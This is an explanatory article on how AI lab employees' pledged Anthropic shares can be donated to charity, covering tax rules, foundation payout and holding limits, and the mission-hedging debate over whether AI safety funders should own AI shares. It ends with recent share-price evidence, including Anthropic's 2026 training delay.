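Grants take longer to reach some recipients than others. A donor-advised fund can pay an established US charity fairly easily. It cannot make grants to individuals, so an independent safety researcher needs a charity to receive the money on their behalf. If the grant is to a company, the fund's sponsor must ensure the money goes to a charitable purpose and collect reports on how the company spends it.

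Recipients can normally keep the money once it arrives, but some charities had to return grants from FTX's Future Fund after FTX collapsed. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that charities wouldn't have to return gifts from Anthropic's staff even if the whole AI industry failed, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

### Which vehicle holds the shares

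The main alternatives to a donor-advised fund are keeping the shares and promising to give them later, setting up a private foundation, and using a limited liability company (LLC), as Anthropic did for its Public Benefit Fund. Federal tax law treats these options very differently in its rules on deductions (section 170 of the Internal Revenue Code), minimum payouts (section 4942) and holdings in a single business (section 4943).

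| | Personal pledge | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation | Company-owned LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the shares | The donor | The sponsor, with the donor's advice | The foundation's board, which the donor can lead | The company |
| Minimum yearly payout | None | None | About 5% of investment assets | None |
| Limit on holding one company | None | Generally 20% of the votes, including those of the donor and close family | The same | None |
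| Deduction for listed shares owned for over a year | None until the gift | Market value, up to 30% of the donor's yearly income | Market value, up to 20% of the donor's yearly income | None until the LLC gives to charity, then up to 10% of the company's taxable income |

Tax is one reason so much of the promised money is in shares. If a highly paid Californian sells shares that cost almost nothing, federal and state taxes can take about 37% of the proceeds. A donor who sells $1 million of such shares and gives away what remains can donate only about $630,000. If she gives the shares to a donor-advised fund instead, the fund's sponsor can sell them tax-free and keep the full $1 million for grants. A private foundation pays 1.39% tax on its investment gains.

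The deduction is a smaller benefit for people who have suddenly become rich, because their income limits how much they can deduct. If Ruth earns $500,000 a year, she can deduct at most $150,000 of donated shares each year. She can carry the unused part forward for up to five years, so deducting her own 5,000 shares, worth $415,000 at the listing price, would take three years. She gets no deduction for Anthropic's match. Since January 2026, gifts have also been deductible only above 0.5% of the donor's income, which is $2,500 for Ruth.

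Donor-advised funds had a much bigger tax advantage over private foundations before the listing. A donor who gave unlisted shares to a private foundation could deduct only their original cost, which for an early employee might be a few cents each. If the shares went to a donor-advised fund, the donor could deduct their market value. Donors can now also deduct the market value of listed shares they give to a foundation, although shares still under lock-up may not qualify.

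The 20% limit won't force many sales. It restricts how much of a company a charity owns, so a foundation can keep all its money in Anthropic if its stake is small enough. All the employees' pledged shares and the match together come to about 6% of Anthropic's existing shares, spread over many separate funds. A charity that receives a gift above the limit generally has five years to sell the excess. Nearly every state also requires charities to diversify, but allows exceptions when a concentrated holding would better serve the charity's purposes.

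The co-founders might have to be more careful, because together they control, through one special share, 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. If all seven gave to a single foundation, their own votes could count towards its 20% limit, and it might have to sell Anthropic shares sooner than they wished. Giving to separate foundations would probably avoid this.

A foundation must pay out 5% of the average value of its investments each year, so its minimum payout rises and falls with the share price. If one co-founder gave a foundation $16 billion of Anthropic shares and the price stayed the same, the foundation would have to pay out about $800 million a year. If the price halved, the minimum would fall to about $400 million. The foundation can meet the requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, which has no deadline for passing the money on.

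The foundation also has until the end of the following year to make each year's payments. If the co-founder transferred the shares in December 2027, soon after the lock-up ended, the first full year's $800 million would not be due until the end of 2029.

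## Why might a safety funder want to own AI shares?

AI shares work as insurance only if they rise when an extra dollar of safety spending does more good. If they do, a safety funder should own some, even if they earn a little less on average than other investments. But if an extra dollar does less good when AI moves fast, the funder should own fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor would.

### Roth Tran's model of a foundation

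Mission hedging came out of the argument over whether foundations and universities should sell their fossil fuel shares. Some endowments were selling, while others kept what Roth Tran calls a firewall between their investments and their grants, and bought whatever offered the best return for its risk. She argued that neither group considered when it would need the money.

In her model, a foundation exists to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking. The foundation invests its endowment, an event changes both the amount of smoking and the value of the investments, and the foundation then spends everything it has. In an example from the American Economic Association, a tobacco company gets the advertising laws weakened, so its share price rises and the foundation has more money to fight smoking.

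Roth Tran worked out what happens if the foundation moves a little money from one asset, *k*, to another, *j*. For each dollar of endowment, the expected good changes in proportion to:

Cov(*V*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ) + E(*V*) × E(*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ)

*V* is the value per dollar, or how much good one more dollar of spending does once the foundation knows how things turned out. The returns on the two assets are *r*ⱼ and *r*ₖ, and E is an average over all possible outcomes. Cov is covariance, the correlation of two quantities multiplied by their standard deviations. It is large when the quantities move together and both move a lot.

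The part after the plus sign describes ordinary investing, where a higher average return is better. The divestment debate had left out the covariance. If tobacco shares do better than other shares mainly when a dollar does the most good, the foundation should own more of them than an ordinary investor would, even if that means accepting a slightly lower average return.

Concentrating money in one industry goes against the usual advice to diversify. An ordinary investor spreads money over many companies so that one company's losses hardly matter. But a change in smoking rates affects a tobacco company and a lung cancer charity much more than the rest of the economy, so the charity may want to keep some of the risk that other investors get rid of.

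The result depends on three assumptions:

- The same events push the harmful activity and the share price in the same direction.
- A dollar does more good when there is more of the harmful activity.
- Buying the shares does not itself increase the harmful activity.

Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good when a problem is worse. First, each further loss can do more harm than the one before. For example, losing its last patch of habitat hurts a species far more than losing its first. Second, the same charitable work may achieve more when the problem is bigger. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit will help more people if more people smoke.

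She was fairly relaxed about the effect of buying the shares, because one foundation's trades are tiny compared with the stock market. She cited a model in which environmentally minded investors change a polluting company's behaviour only if they provide at least a fifth of its investment. Anthropic is unusual because the shares promised to charity come to nearly a fifth of the company. The threshold comes from a model of pollution and may not apply to an AI lab, but these holders own too much of Anthropic for us to assume that their decisions make no difference.

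A fuller version of the model also includes the loss of donors who dislike the investments and the discomfort of the foundation's managers. With these included, the best holding could be large or zero, and Roth Tran concludes that each foundation has to work it out for itself. Roth Tran published the final version of the paper in an economics journal in 2019.

### Hillebrandt's extension to AI

*Generalized 'mission hedging'* (Hauke Hillebrandt, 2018) extends the idea from foundations to individual donors, governments and people choosing a career. In one example, a donor worried about advanced AI buys shares in the big technology companies and gives the profits to groups working on the risks.

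Hillebrandt illustrated the mechanism with climate change. In his example, a foundation has $1 million and spends only its yearly profits, and mild and severe warming are equally likely. He measured the good the foundation does in QALYs, or years of healthy life.

| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
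| QALYs per $1,000 spent | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| QALYs with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| QALYs with a diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

With oil shares, the foundation earns 30% less money on average but does 11% more good. Part of that advantage comes from counting only the profits. If the foundation spent the whole $1 million as well as the profits, oil shares would do only about 0.5% more good, because most of its money would be the same either way. A hedge can only make much difference if the shares' gains and losses are large compared with the total the funder has to spend.

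Hillebrandt prefers shares in companies that cause the problem to shares in companies that merely tend to do well when it gets worse. Makers of medical devices may sell more when people are ill, but their sales can also rise when health is good, so their shares are an unreliable hedge for a health charity. He also warns that some companies hedge against their own decline, as the meat company Tyson has by investing in plant-based burgers. Anthropic should be a better hedge on both counts than a large company such as Google, which has many other sources of income, although a single lab can also lose out to its rivals.

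A donor who buys listed shares from another investor gives the company no new money, and neither does an employee who keeps shares she already has. Hillebrandt contrasts buying listed shares with funding a start-up that might never have existed otherwise, where the investor may help cause the harm. Jaan Tallinn's part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 was much closer to funding a start-up. Whether it did any harm depends on whether Anthropic has made AI more or less dangerous, which people in the field disagree about.

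Timing is the hardest condition to meet for AI. Hillebrandt mentions the saying that "you cannot short the apocalypse", meaning that a bet on disaster is useless if nobody can spend the winnings. He also suggests that the value of each dollar spent on a problem could rise as the problem gets worse, then fall once it is too late to act. AI shares could therefore be a good hedge against fast progress that still leaves a few years to respond, but close to useless if the dangerous part takes only a few months. Many of the shares promised to AI safety are still under lock-up, which makes very fast progress even harder to hedge against.

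### A $100 million fund in two possible futures

Suppose a safety fund has $100 million, and AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. AI shares double in value if progress is fast and halve if it is slow. A diversified portfolio grows to 1.25 times its original value in either case.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund in AI shares | $200m | $50m | $125m |
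| Fund in a diversified portfolio | $125m | $125m | $125m |

The average is the same, so an investor who cared only about money would choose the diversified portfolio to avoid the risk. The safety fund also has to consider what a dollar will buy in each case.

If a dollar does 3 units of good in the fast case and 1 in the slow case, AI shares produce 600 million units in the fast case and 50 million in the slow case, an average of 325 million. The diversified portfolio produces 375 million and 125 million, an average of 250 million. The fund does 30% more good with AI shares, although it has no more money on average.

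Suppose instead that a dollar does only 0.5 units of good in the fast case, and still 1 in the slow case. AI shares then produce 100 million units in the fast case and 50 million in the slow case, an average of 75 million. The diversified portfolio averages 93.75 million, so AI shares now do 20% less good.

| Value per dollar, fast and slow | AI shares | Diversified portfolio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
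| 3 and 1 | 325m | 250m | +75m |
| 1 and 1 | 125m | 125m | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 75m | 93.75m | −18.75m |

Each gap is exactly the covariance between the return on AI shares and the value per dollar, multiplied by the $100 million. This follows from a general identity that *When to diversify?* uses to analyse charitable investments:

average good per dollar invested = average return × average value per dollar + covariance

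The diversified portfolio returns the same in both cases, so its return has zero covariance with the value of a dollar. AI shares return 1.25 on average. In the fast case they return 0.75 more than that, and if a dollar is worth 3 units, it is worth 1 more than its average of 2. The product of these two differences is 0.75. In the slow case both are below average by the same amounts, so the product is again 0.75. The covariance is therefore 0.75, and multiplying it by $100 million gives the gap of 75 million units.

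When a dollar is worth only 0.5 in the fast case, its average value is 0.75. In the fast case, the return is 0.75 above its average and the value per dollar is 0.25 below its average. In the slow case, the return is 0.75 below and the value per dollar is 0.25 above. Multiplying the two differences gives −0.1875 in each case, which accounts for the loss of 18.75 million units.

The fund could give up quite a lot of average return for a good hedge. With values of 3 in the fast case and 1 in the other, AI shares would still be worth as much to the fund as the diversified portfolio if they rose by only half in the fast case instead of doubling. They would then earn nothing on average, while the portfolio earned 25%.

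### Mission leveraging

If a dollar does less good when AI moves fast, the fund should look for assets that perform well when AI moves slowly. If each dollar produces 0.5 units of good in the fast case and 1 in the slow case, an asset that halved in the fast case and doubled in the slow one would produce an average of 112.5 million units, compared with 93.75 million for the diversified portfolio. Few such assets exist, so in practice the fund would hold fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor.

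This is mission leveraging, the reverse of mission hedging, because the fund holds assets that gain value when its problem gets easier. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* explains the difference by looking at the total outcome, including what other people do. A funder who hedges does the most good when the world is otherwise going badly, which makes bad outcomes less bad, while one who leverages does the most good when the world is already going well. Both strategies increase the average amount of good, but leveraging also makes the total outcome more uncertain.

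The essay also points out that AI shares work as a hedge only if they rise when a dollar does more good. A common mistake is to think it is enough for them to rise when the world gets more dangerous. A funder can therefore be sure that fast AI progress is frightening and still not know whether to own AI shares.

Michael Dickens, in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, most promising first. If powerful AI is decades away, somebody else will probably draw the crucial idea later anyway, so paying for it now changes little. If powerful AI is close, few draws are left and each one matters more. On this view, a dollar of safety funding does more good when AI progress is faster, so AI shares are a hedge.

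Dickens also considers an all-or-nothing case, in which researchers either solve enough of the safety problem before powerful AI arrives or fail. If AI arrives too soon for any realistic amount of research to be enough, an extra dollar achieves almost nothing. It would have done more in a slower world where success was still possible. In another version, funders can let their wealth grow until powerful AI arrives, so a slower world gives the money longer to grow. In that version, he could not find any reasonable inputs that favoured hedging with the next dollar.

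Value per dollar also falls in the fast case if many donors own the same shares. When Anthropic's share price doubles, so do thousands of charitable accounts, and the most promising safety projects may already have all the money they can use. *When to diversify?* considers donors in the effective altruism movement whose combined wealth is 30% in one risky asset, and finds a large negative covariance between the payoff from holding more of that asset and value per dollar. For AI safety, fast progress also makes funding more urgent, which raises value per dollar. Which effect is larger depends on how much the other donors actually give.

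### How large should the hedge be?

The two-case example misleadingly implies that the fund should put everything into AI shares if they are even slightly the better choice. That follows from assuming that, within each case, the two hundred millionth dollar does as much good as the first. In reality, a funder pays for the best projects first, so later dollars do less good.

Dickens built a model that includes these diminishing returns. In one version, the remaining harm equals the size of the problem divided by the money available, so doubling the money halves the harm. Suppose the problem is three times as large in the fast case. If the fund puts everything into AI shares, the average remaining harm is about 9% higher than with the diversified portfolio, because the fund has so little money in the slow case. The best allocation to AI shares is about 45%, which makes the average remaining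 harm about 7% lower than with the diversified portfolio.

The calculation also applies to the field as a whole. If all safety money were in AI shares, an extra dollar would do more than five times as much good in the slow case as in the fast one, even though the fast case is the larger problem. In that case, a new donor should choose other investments.

For a general answer, Dickens replaces the two cases with a continuous range of possibilities. The best share of the fund's wealth to put into the hedge is:

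*h* = *ρσ*_b / (*γσ*_h)

- *h* is the hedge's share of the fund's wealth.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the hedge's return and growth in the mission target, which here is the pace of AI progress.
- *σ*_b is the volatility of the mission target.
- *σ*_h is the volatility of the hedge.
- *γ* is risk aversion, which measures how quickly value per dollar falls as the fund gets richer. If *γ* is 1, doubling the budget halves the value of a further dollar. If it is 2, doubling the budget cuts that value to a quarter.

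Dickens defines the "hedge" in this formula as an asset uncorrelated with the diversified portfolio. An investor could roughly create one by buying AI shares and betting against the stock market as a whole. In practice, the fund would simply own more AI shares than an ordinary investor. In his oil example, an ordinary investor has 10% of her wealth in Exxon Mobil, and one who puts a tenth of her wealth into the hedge has 19%.

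The formula follows from his proof. He assumes that value per dollar rises in proportion to the mission target, and that asset prices and the mission target both follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Because the hedge and the diversified portfolio are uncorrelated, the fund can choose the size of each separately. For the hedge, the problem reduces to choosing *h* to maximise:

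*hα* + *hρσ*_b*σ*_h − ½*γh*²*σ*_h²

Here *α* is the hedge's expected return above that of cash. The middle term is the benefit of having more money when it does more good, and the last term is the cost of the extra risk. The maximum is where the slope is zero, so *α* + *ρσ*_b*σ*_h = *γhσ*_h². Dickens sets *α* to zero, because in an efficient market an asset with no correlation to the best diversified portfolio should earn no more than cash. Dividing both sides by *γσ*_h² then gives his formula.

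Suppose the correlation is 0.3, AI progress has a volatility of 15%, the hedge has a volatility of 18% and risk aversion is 1.5. The hedge should then be (0.3 × 0.15) / (1.5 × 0.18), or about 17% of the fund's wealth. If the hedge were three times as volatile, as shares in a single AI company might be, the fund would need only a third as much, or less than 6%.

Dickens tried correlations from 0.25 to 0.9 and volatilities of the mission target from 3%, his estimate for carbon emissions, to 20%, a high estimate for AI progress. The hedge came to between 1.7% and 29% of everything the fund invests. That total can exceed the fund's own wealth, because in the model the fund often borrows to invest more. In his own judgement, the hedge should account for 5% to 20% of the portfolio's risk. He later decided that a correlation of 0.9 was too optimistic and 0.5 a more sensible upper limit, which would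 lower the top of the model's range from 29% to about 18%. Most of the correlations he measured were below 0.5.

The benefit is also small. With the inputs that gave a 17% hedge, the hedge is worth about as much as an extra 0.07% a year on the whole fund, or $70,000 a year for a $100 million fund. A fund that cannot borrow has to sell some of its diversified investments to buy the hedge, and Dickens found that such a fund should usually not hedge. For donors who already have much of their money in one company, he found that diversifying was a better use of the next dollar than hedging.

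The size of the best hedge depends heavily on the assumption that value per dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. If it rose with the square root of progress, the best hedge would be half as large, and if it rose with the square, twice as large. If it fell as progress sped up, *h* would be negative and the fund should bet against AI shares, which is mission leveraging again. *When to diversify?* suggests that a donor who cares only about AI risk could plausibly hold 20% in AI shares, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between the shares' returns and value per dollar. That is far less concentrated than a fund that holds only Anthropic shares.

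### Hedging is different from expecting AI shares to do well

Many people who worry about AI also think investors underestimate how fast it will advance. If they are right, AI shares are underpriced and will probably beat the market. Dickens points out that buying them for this reason is ordinary profit-seeking, not mission hedging.

In the two-case example, AI shares and the diversified portfolio have the same average return, so any advantage has to come from the hedge. Suppose the fund's managers believe the fast case has a 70% chance, while the share price reflects a 50% chance. They would expect AI shares to return 1.55 times their money and the portfolio to return 1.25 times. A museum that shared this belief would have the same reason to buy, even though money is no more useful to it when AI moves fast.

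Dickens writes this belief as *α*, and a small change in it can outweigh the entire benefit of hedging. With the inputs above, that benefit is equivalent to a return of about 0.8% a year on each dollar in the hedge. If the managers also expect the hedge to earn an extra 1% a year, the best holding rises from 17% of the fund's wealth to 37%. If they expect it to lose 1% a year, they should not own it at all.

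Dickens found the same sensitivity when he compared AI shares with other investments. Under assumptions fairly unfavourable to hedging, AI shares had to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to be better than a global mix of shares and bonds, but by ten points to be better than the more aggressive portfolio he preferred, which favours cheap shares and shares that have recently risen. He thought it 70% likely that AI safety donors should not mission hedge with their next dollar, and 60% likely that they should not buy extra AI shares for any reason.

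## Do AI share prices rise when safety money is most needed?

As far as anyone has measured, AI share prices are only loosely linked to the need for safety money. In 2022, Dickens found a correlation of about 0.2 between an industry's revenue and its share returns. He also found that AI-related shares tracked AI progress hardly better than the stock market as a whole did. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but too few years have passed to confirm or overturn his result.

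### How uneven is AI progress?

A hedge protects only against surprises. If AI improved by exactly 40% every year, safety funders could plan for it and would gain nothing from a hedge. The best size for a hedge therefore depends on how volatile AI progress is. Nobody can observe that directly, so Dickens estimated it from industry revenue, benchmark scores and forecasts.

| Measure | What he calculated | Volatility |
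|---|---|---|
| Industry revenue | Yearly growth in US industries, 1973–2013 | 17.6% |
| Industry revenue against the market | The same, minus growth across all industries | 19.9% |
| Benchmarks | Yearly improvement on AI tests, 1985–2019 | 15.4% |
| Forecasts, at one moment | Disagreement among forecasters | 8.9% |
| Forecasts, over time | Changes in the combined forecast | 4.3% |

The best data, from 1973–2013, are also the least relevant, because AI was barely an industry then. Dickens therefore assumed that AI would behave like the average of 66 other industries, weighted by size. The benchmark scores came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which had collected results in chess, Atari games, image recognition and other tasks. Until 2003 the collection contained only chess ratings. Average improvement was 11% a year over the whole period and 41% a year in 2015–2019,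 but volatility was nearly the same, so faster progress isn't necessarily more uneven.

The forecasts came from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Dickens used predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person across most tasks. He measured the speed of progress as 1 divided by the number of years left, so a forecast that moved from 20 years away to 10 would count as a doubling. He called this step questionable. But forecasts are his only measure that directly concerns the AI that safety funders worry about, and they gave the lowest volatility.

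Dickens's average was 13.7% when he weighted the three kinds of measure equally. He also discusses an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that benchmarks reveal almost nothing about how close AGI is. Dickens replies that share prices may well follow real progress more closely than they follow benchmarks. If so, his benchmark correlations understate the link between share prices and real progress, but he had no way to check this.

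### Do the shares follow it?

Dickens found an average correlation of 0.21 between an industry's yearly revenue growth and its share returns. The correlation fell to 0.04 when he subtracted the movements of the whole market from both. The lower figure matters more to a hedger, who already owns some AI shares in a diversified portfolio and wants to know whether extra ones will pay off when AI in particular does well. This evidence suggests they barely would, although the correlation varied a lot between industries.

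Using revenue probably also makes the hedge look better than it is. Dickens would have preferred to measure each industry's output, but he lacked good data. Revenue is more directly connected to profits than output is. If competition halves the price of an AI service and customers use twice as much of it, revenue stays the same while the amount of AI in use doubles.

He then tried semiconductor shares, the closest industry to AI with a long enough record. The last column of the table is for an investor who buys semiconductor shares and bets an equal amount against the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

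| Measure of AI progress | Semiconductor shares | S&P 500 | Semiconductors minus S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, 2008–2021 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Growth in computation used for training, 2012–2021 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Growth in model size, 2012–2021 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Dickens concluded that there was no reason to hedge with semiconductor shares, because the S&P 500 worked about as well. The last column supports hedging more than he suggests, since 0.41 and 0.46 are respectable correlations for the market-adjusted bet that his formula calls for. However, each rests on about ten yearly figures, and a correlation based on ten pairs of numbers has to exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Both are also correlations with the size of AI models, and the correlation between semiconductor shares and what the models could do was only 0.17.

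Dickens couldn't test AI companies themselves. He found about a dozen funds that specialised in AI shares, but all except one were less than four years old. The biggest AI research programmes also belonged to companies such as Google, whose share price depended mostly on other things. A better-chosen portfolio might do better than semiconductors, but he was 85% confident that no hedge with a reasonable expected return would have a correlation above 0.5.

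These estimates imply a small hedge. With a correlation of 0.2, a volatility of 13.7% for AI progress and 18% for the hedge, and a risk aversion of 2, the formula from the previous section gives:

(0.2 × 0.137) / (2 × 0.18) ≈ 0.076

A $100 million fund would put about $7.6 million into AI shares beyond those in its diversified portfolio. The amount would be $1.5 million with the market-adjusted correlation of 0.04, and about $17.5 million with 0.46, the most favourable figure in the last column.

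### Why a diversified portfolio with borrowing usually won

Dickens focused less on the ideal portfolio than on whether donors should put their next dollar into AI shares or a diversified portfolio. He imagined donors who had half their money in a few legacy holdings, such as shares in a company they had founded, and who could sell a little to buy something else.

In his figures, AI shares earned 7% a year with a volatility of 25%. A global mix of shares and bonds earned 5% with a volatility of 9%, low enough that a fund could borrow to buy more of it. A fund with $100 could borrow $233 at 2% interest and own $333 of the mix. It would earn about $16.70 a year and pay about $4.70 in interest, for a return of 12% at a volatility of 30%. AI shares, at 7%, then have to make up the gap of five percentage points by doing well when money does more good.

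The hedge seldom beat the leveraged portfolio. It needed a correlation of at least 0.3 if AI progress had a volatility of 15%, and 0.5 if the volatility was 10%. At lower volatilities, no plausible correlation was enough. The hedge looked worse than the more aggressive portfolio that Dickens preferred, even with optimistic inputs. He was also 90% confident that his other assumptions, taken together, made hedging look better than it was.

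Hedging helps ordinary businesses much more than it helps AI safety funders. Dickens gives the example of a bakery with a 10% profit margin whose only cost is wheat. A 5% rise in the wheat price wipes out nearly half its profit, so it badly needs protection. But if AI progress turns out 5% faster than expected, a dollar of safety money probably becomes only slightly more useful.

But his conclusion depends on cheap borrowing, which has become the least realistic of his assumptions. If a fund had to pay 5% interest to buy a portfolio that earns 5%, borrowing would add risk and no return. Even at 2% interest, the potential losses would be frightening for a charity. Dickens estimates that a well-diversified portfolio with this much risk would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression and 70% in 2008.

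He accepts that donors who can't borrow should probably put their next dollar into the hedge. His earlier model reached the opposite conclusion for these donors, mainly because it assumed the hedge earned nothing on average, while the new one assumes AI shares earn the same 7% as the US stock market. He also thought that almost no donors in the effective altruism movement borrowed to invest, so the exception may cover most of the people he was writing for. It helps someone choosing between a global index fund and a few more AI shares, but Anthropic's employees already hold far more than his formula would recommend.

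### If the money grows until powerful AI arrives

Dickens thought his other model, in which funders let their wealth grow until powerful AI arrives, might be more accurate. The arrival date is unknown, and the chance that research has made AI safe by then depends on how much wealth the funders have at that point, again with diminishing returns.

If powerful AI arrives early, the fund has less money, so each dollar is worth more. That seems to favour hedging, but an early arrival also gives the hedge little time to grow. In an invented example, AI shares earn 10% a year if powerful AI is five years away and 3% if it is thirty years away, while a diversified portfolio earns 6% either way.

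| $100 million invested in | Powerful AI in 5 years | Powerful AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $161m | $243m |
| Diversified portfolio | $134m | $574m |

With AI shares, the fund is 20% larger in the early case and 58% smaller in the late one. If doubling the money halves the remaining harm, and both dates are equally likely, the average remaining harm is about 12% higher with AI shares, even though the shares' average yearly return is slightly higher.

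Volatility does more damage the longer money stays invested. A fund that loses 50% and then gains 50% has an average return of zero but has lost a quarter of its value. As a rule of thumb, money compounds at the average yearly return minus half the square of the volatility. This reduces growth by about 1.1 percentage points a year for a portfolio with 15% volatility and about 4.5 points for one with 30%. With the same average return, the more volatile portfolio would typically be worth less than half as much as the other after 22 years.

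Dickens chose that kind of horizon because the Metaculus forecast he used had a median of 22 years, with roughly a one in six chance of more than 59 years. A survey of AI researchers had a median of 45 years. The hedge was the better use of the next dollar only with absurd inputs, such as a hedge volatility of 300%, but it lost only narrowly with the most favourable realistic inputs. The best complete portfolio in this model still had 4% to 16% of its investments in the hedge.

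The long horizon looks doubtful in December 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports on an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". If the critical period is a few years long, compounding matters much less, the argument against hedging weakens, and holding on to the money makes less sense. Dickens (2021) had already argued, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, that funders should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* calculates yearly donations from the probability that powerful AI arrives in each future year, but it leaves out investment returns, which the choice between AI shares and other assets depends on.

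### What the years since 2022 add

Anthropic has traded for only two weeks, so the table uses the Nasdaq index as a rough stand-in for AI shares. The capability measure is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a given AI model fails half the time. The returns exclude dividends. The 2026 returns use the 30 November closing levels from a Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

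| Year | Nasdaq | S&P 500 | Time horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −33% | −19% | GPT-3.5: 36 seconds |
| 2023 | +43% | +24% | GPT-4: 5 minutes |
| 2024 | +29% | +23% | o1: 39 minutes |
| 2025 | +20% | +16% | Claude Opus 4.5: nearly 5 hours |
| 2026, to 30 November | +5% | +7% | Claude Opus 4.6 (February): about 12 hours or more |

At first sight, the hedge worked very well. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a time horizon of nine seconds, so time horizons roughly doubled each year up to 2022. They then grew seven- or eightfold in each of the next three years. Over the four complete years, this growth has a correlation of more than 0.95 with the Nasdaq's return.

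Nearly all of that comes from 2022, when shares fell largely because interest rates were rising. METR's early figures are also sparse. By another measure, 2022 might be an excellent year for AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The unfinished fifth year points the other way. Time horizons more than doubled within a few months of Opus 4.5's release, but the Nasdaq gained only about 5% in eleven months. By February, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely.

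Five data points are too few to establish much in any case. With five pairs of numbers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the true correlation were 0.2, a five-year sample could easily show anything from −0.8 to 0.9. Distinguishing a measured correlation of 0.2 from zero would take nearly a century of yearly figures.

The table supports Dickens on one point. The S&P 500 followed METR's measure at least as closely as the Nasdaq did, so an ordinary index fund would have hedged just as well. Progress on this measure was also very regular from 2023 to 2025. If it stays that regular, there will be few surprises to hedge against, however fast progress is.

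A sudden acceleration in AI progress would change these calculations. Dickens tried a volatility of 51% for AI progress, based on one way of converting model size into performance. At that volatility, the hedge beat the global mix with borrowing if its correlation was 0.4 or more. He thought the 51% figure mostly reflected a small and messy sample, but accepted that progress might become much more erratic shortly before transformative AI.

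### When the price and the need part ways

A yearly correlation mixes together good years and bad ones for the hedge. The bad ones are easier to recognise by their causes.

If a rival such as Google builds the most capable model and Anthropic's business customers switch to it, Anthropic's shares will fall. The danger from AI will be no smaller, and it may be larger if the winner is less careful. A fund with shares in every leading lab would offset its loss on Anthropic with gains on the winner. But the promised charity money is nearly all in Anthropic, so its value probably tracks AI progress less closely than the industry's does.

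Or all the labs may improve their AI but make little profit, because they undercut one another's prices. Anthropic's shares could fall a long way if its profits disappoint. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put its valuation at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. If Anthropic kept a fifth of its sales as profit, that would be 200 times its yearly profit. If competition cut that margin to a tenth, the profit on the same sales would halve, and the share price could halve too, even if sales grew as investors had hoped. Buying shares in all the labs would not help, because the gains would go to the thousands of businesses that use AI. In this case, a global index fund might be the better hedge.

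Regulation is harder to classify. Amodei wants the government to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up. A strict rule of that kind could delay new products and lower share prices while making AI less dangerous, so donors would have less money when the danger is lower, as a hedge intends. But a pause would also give researchers more time, which is useful only if someone funds their work. A dollar might therefore do more good during a successful pause than before it. Much depends on whether funders think safety research would otherwise run out of time, or whether they mainly paid for the campaign that won the pause.

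Finally, the money may come too late unless the transition to AGI is gradual enough to leave time to spend it. In 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a gradual transition a 69% chance, while Dickens put 70% on a fast one. Anthropic's co-founders can't freely sell their shares until November 2027, and a new research group needs months to hire after it receives a grant. If the dangerous part of the transition begins in early 2027 and lasts half a year, the co-founders' shares could rise tenfold and still not fund any extra researchers in time.

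### Two days in November

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's model. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% that day.

Nothing suggests that the proof caused the fall. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, attributes it to a wider retreat from AI shares, with investors worried about interest rates, the removal of Nvidia's chief executive and slow returns on AI spending. Nvidia and its rival AMD each fell by more than 13%. Neither Almazora nor Reuters mentions the proof. On the following Monday, after investors had had a weekend to read about the proof, Anthropic slipped again, even though the Nasdaq rose sharply.

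A proof in pure mathematics earns no revenue, and investors may already have expected Claude to be that good. But for a safety funder, the proof was strong evidence that AI could do research at the highest level, and it came on a day when safety donors who held Anthropic shares became poorer.

Something closer to a direct test came ten days later, on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. If investors valued Anthropic mainly for moving fast, the shares should have dropped. The news came out before the market opened, judging by the timestamp on *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% at the open. They closed up 15.86% at $106.45.

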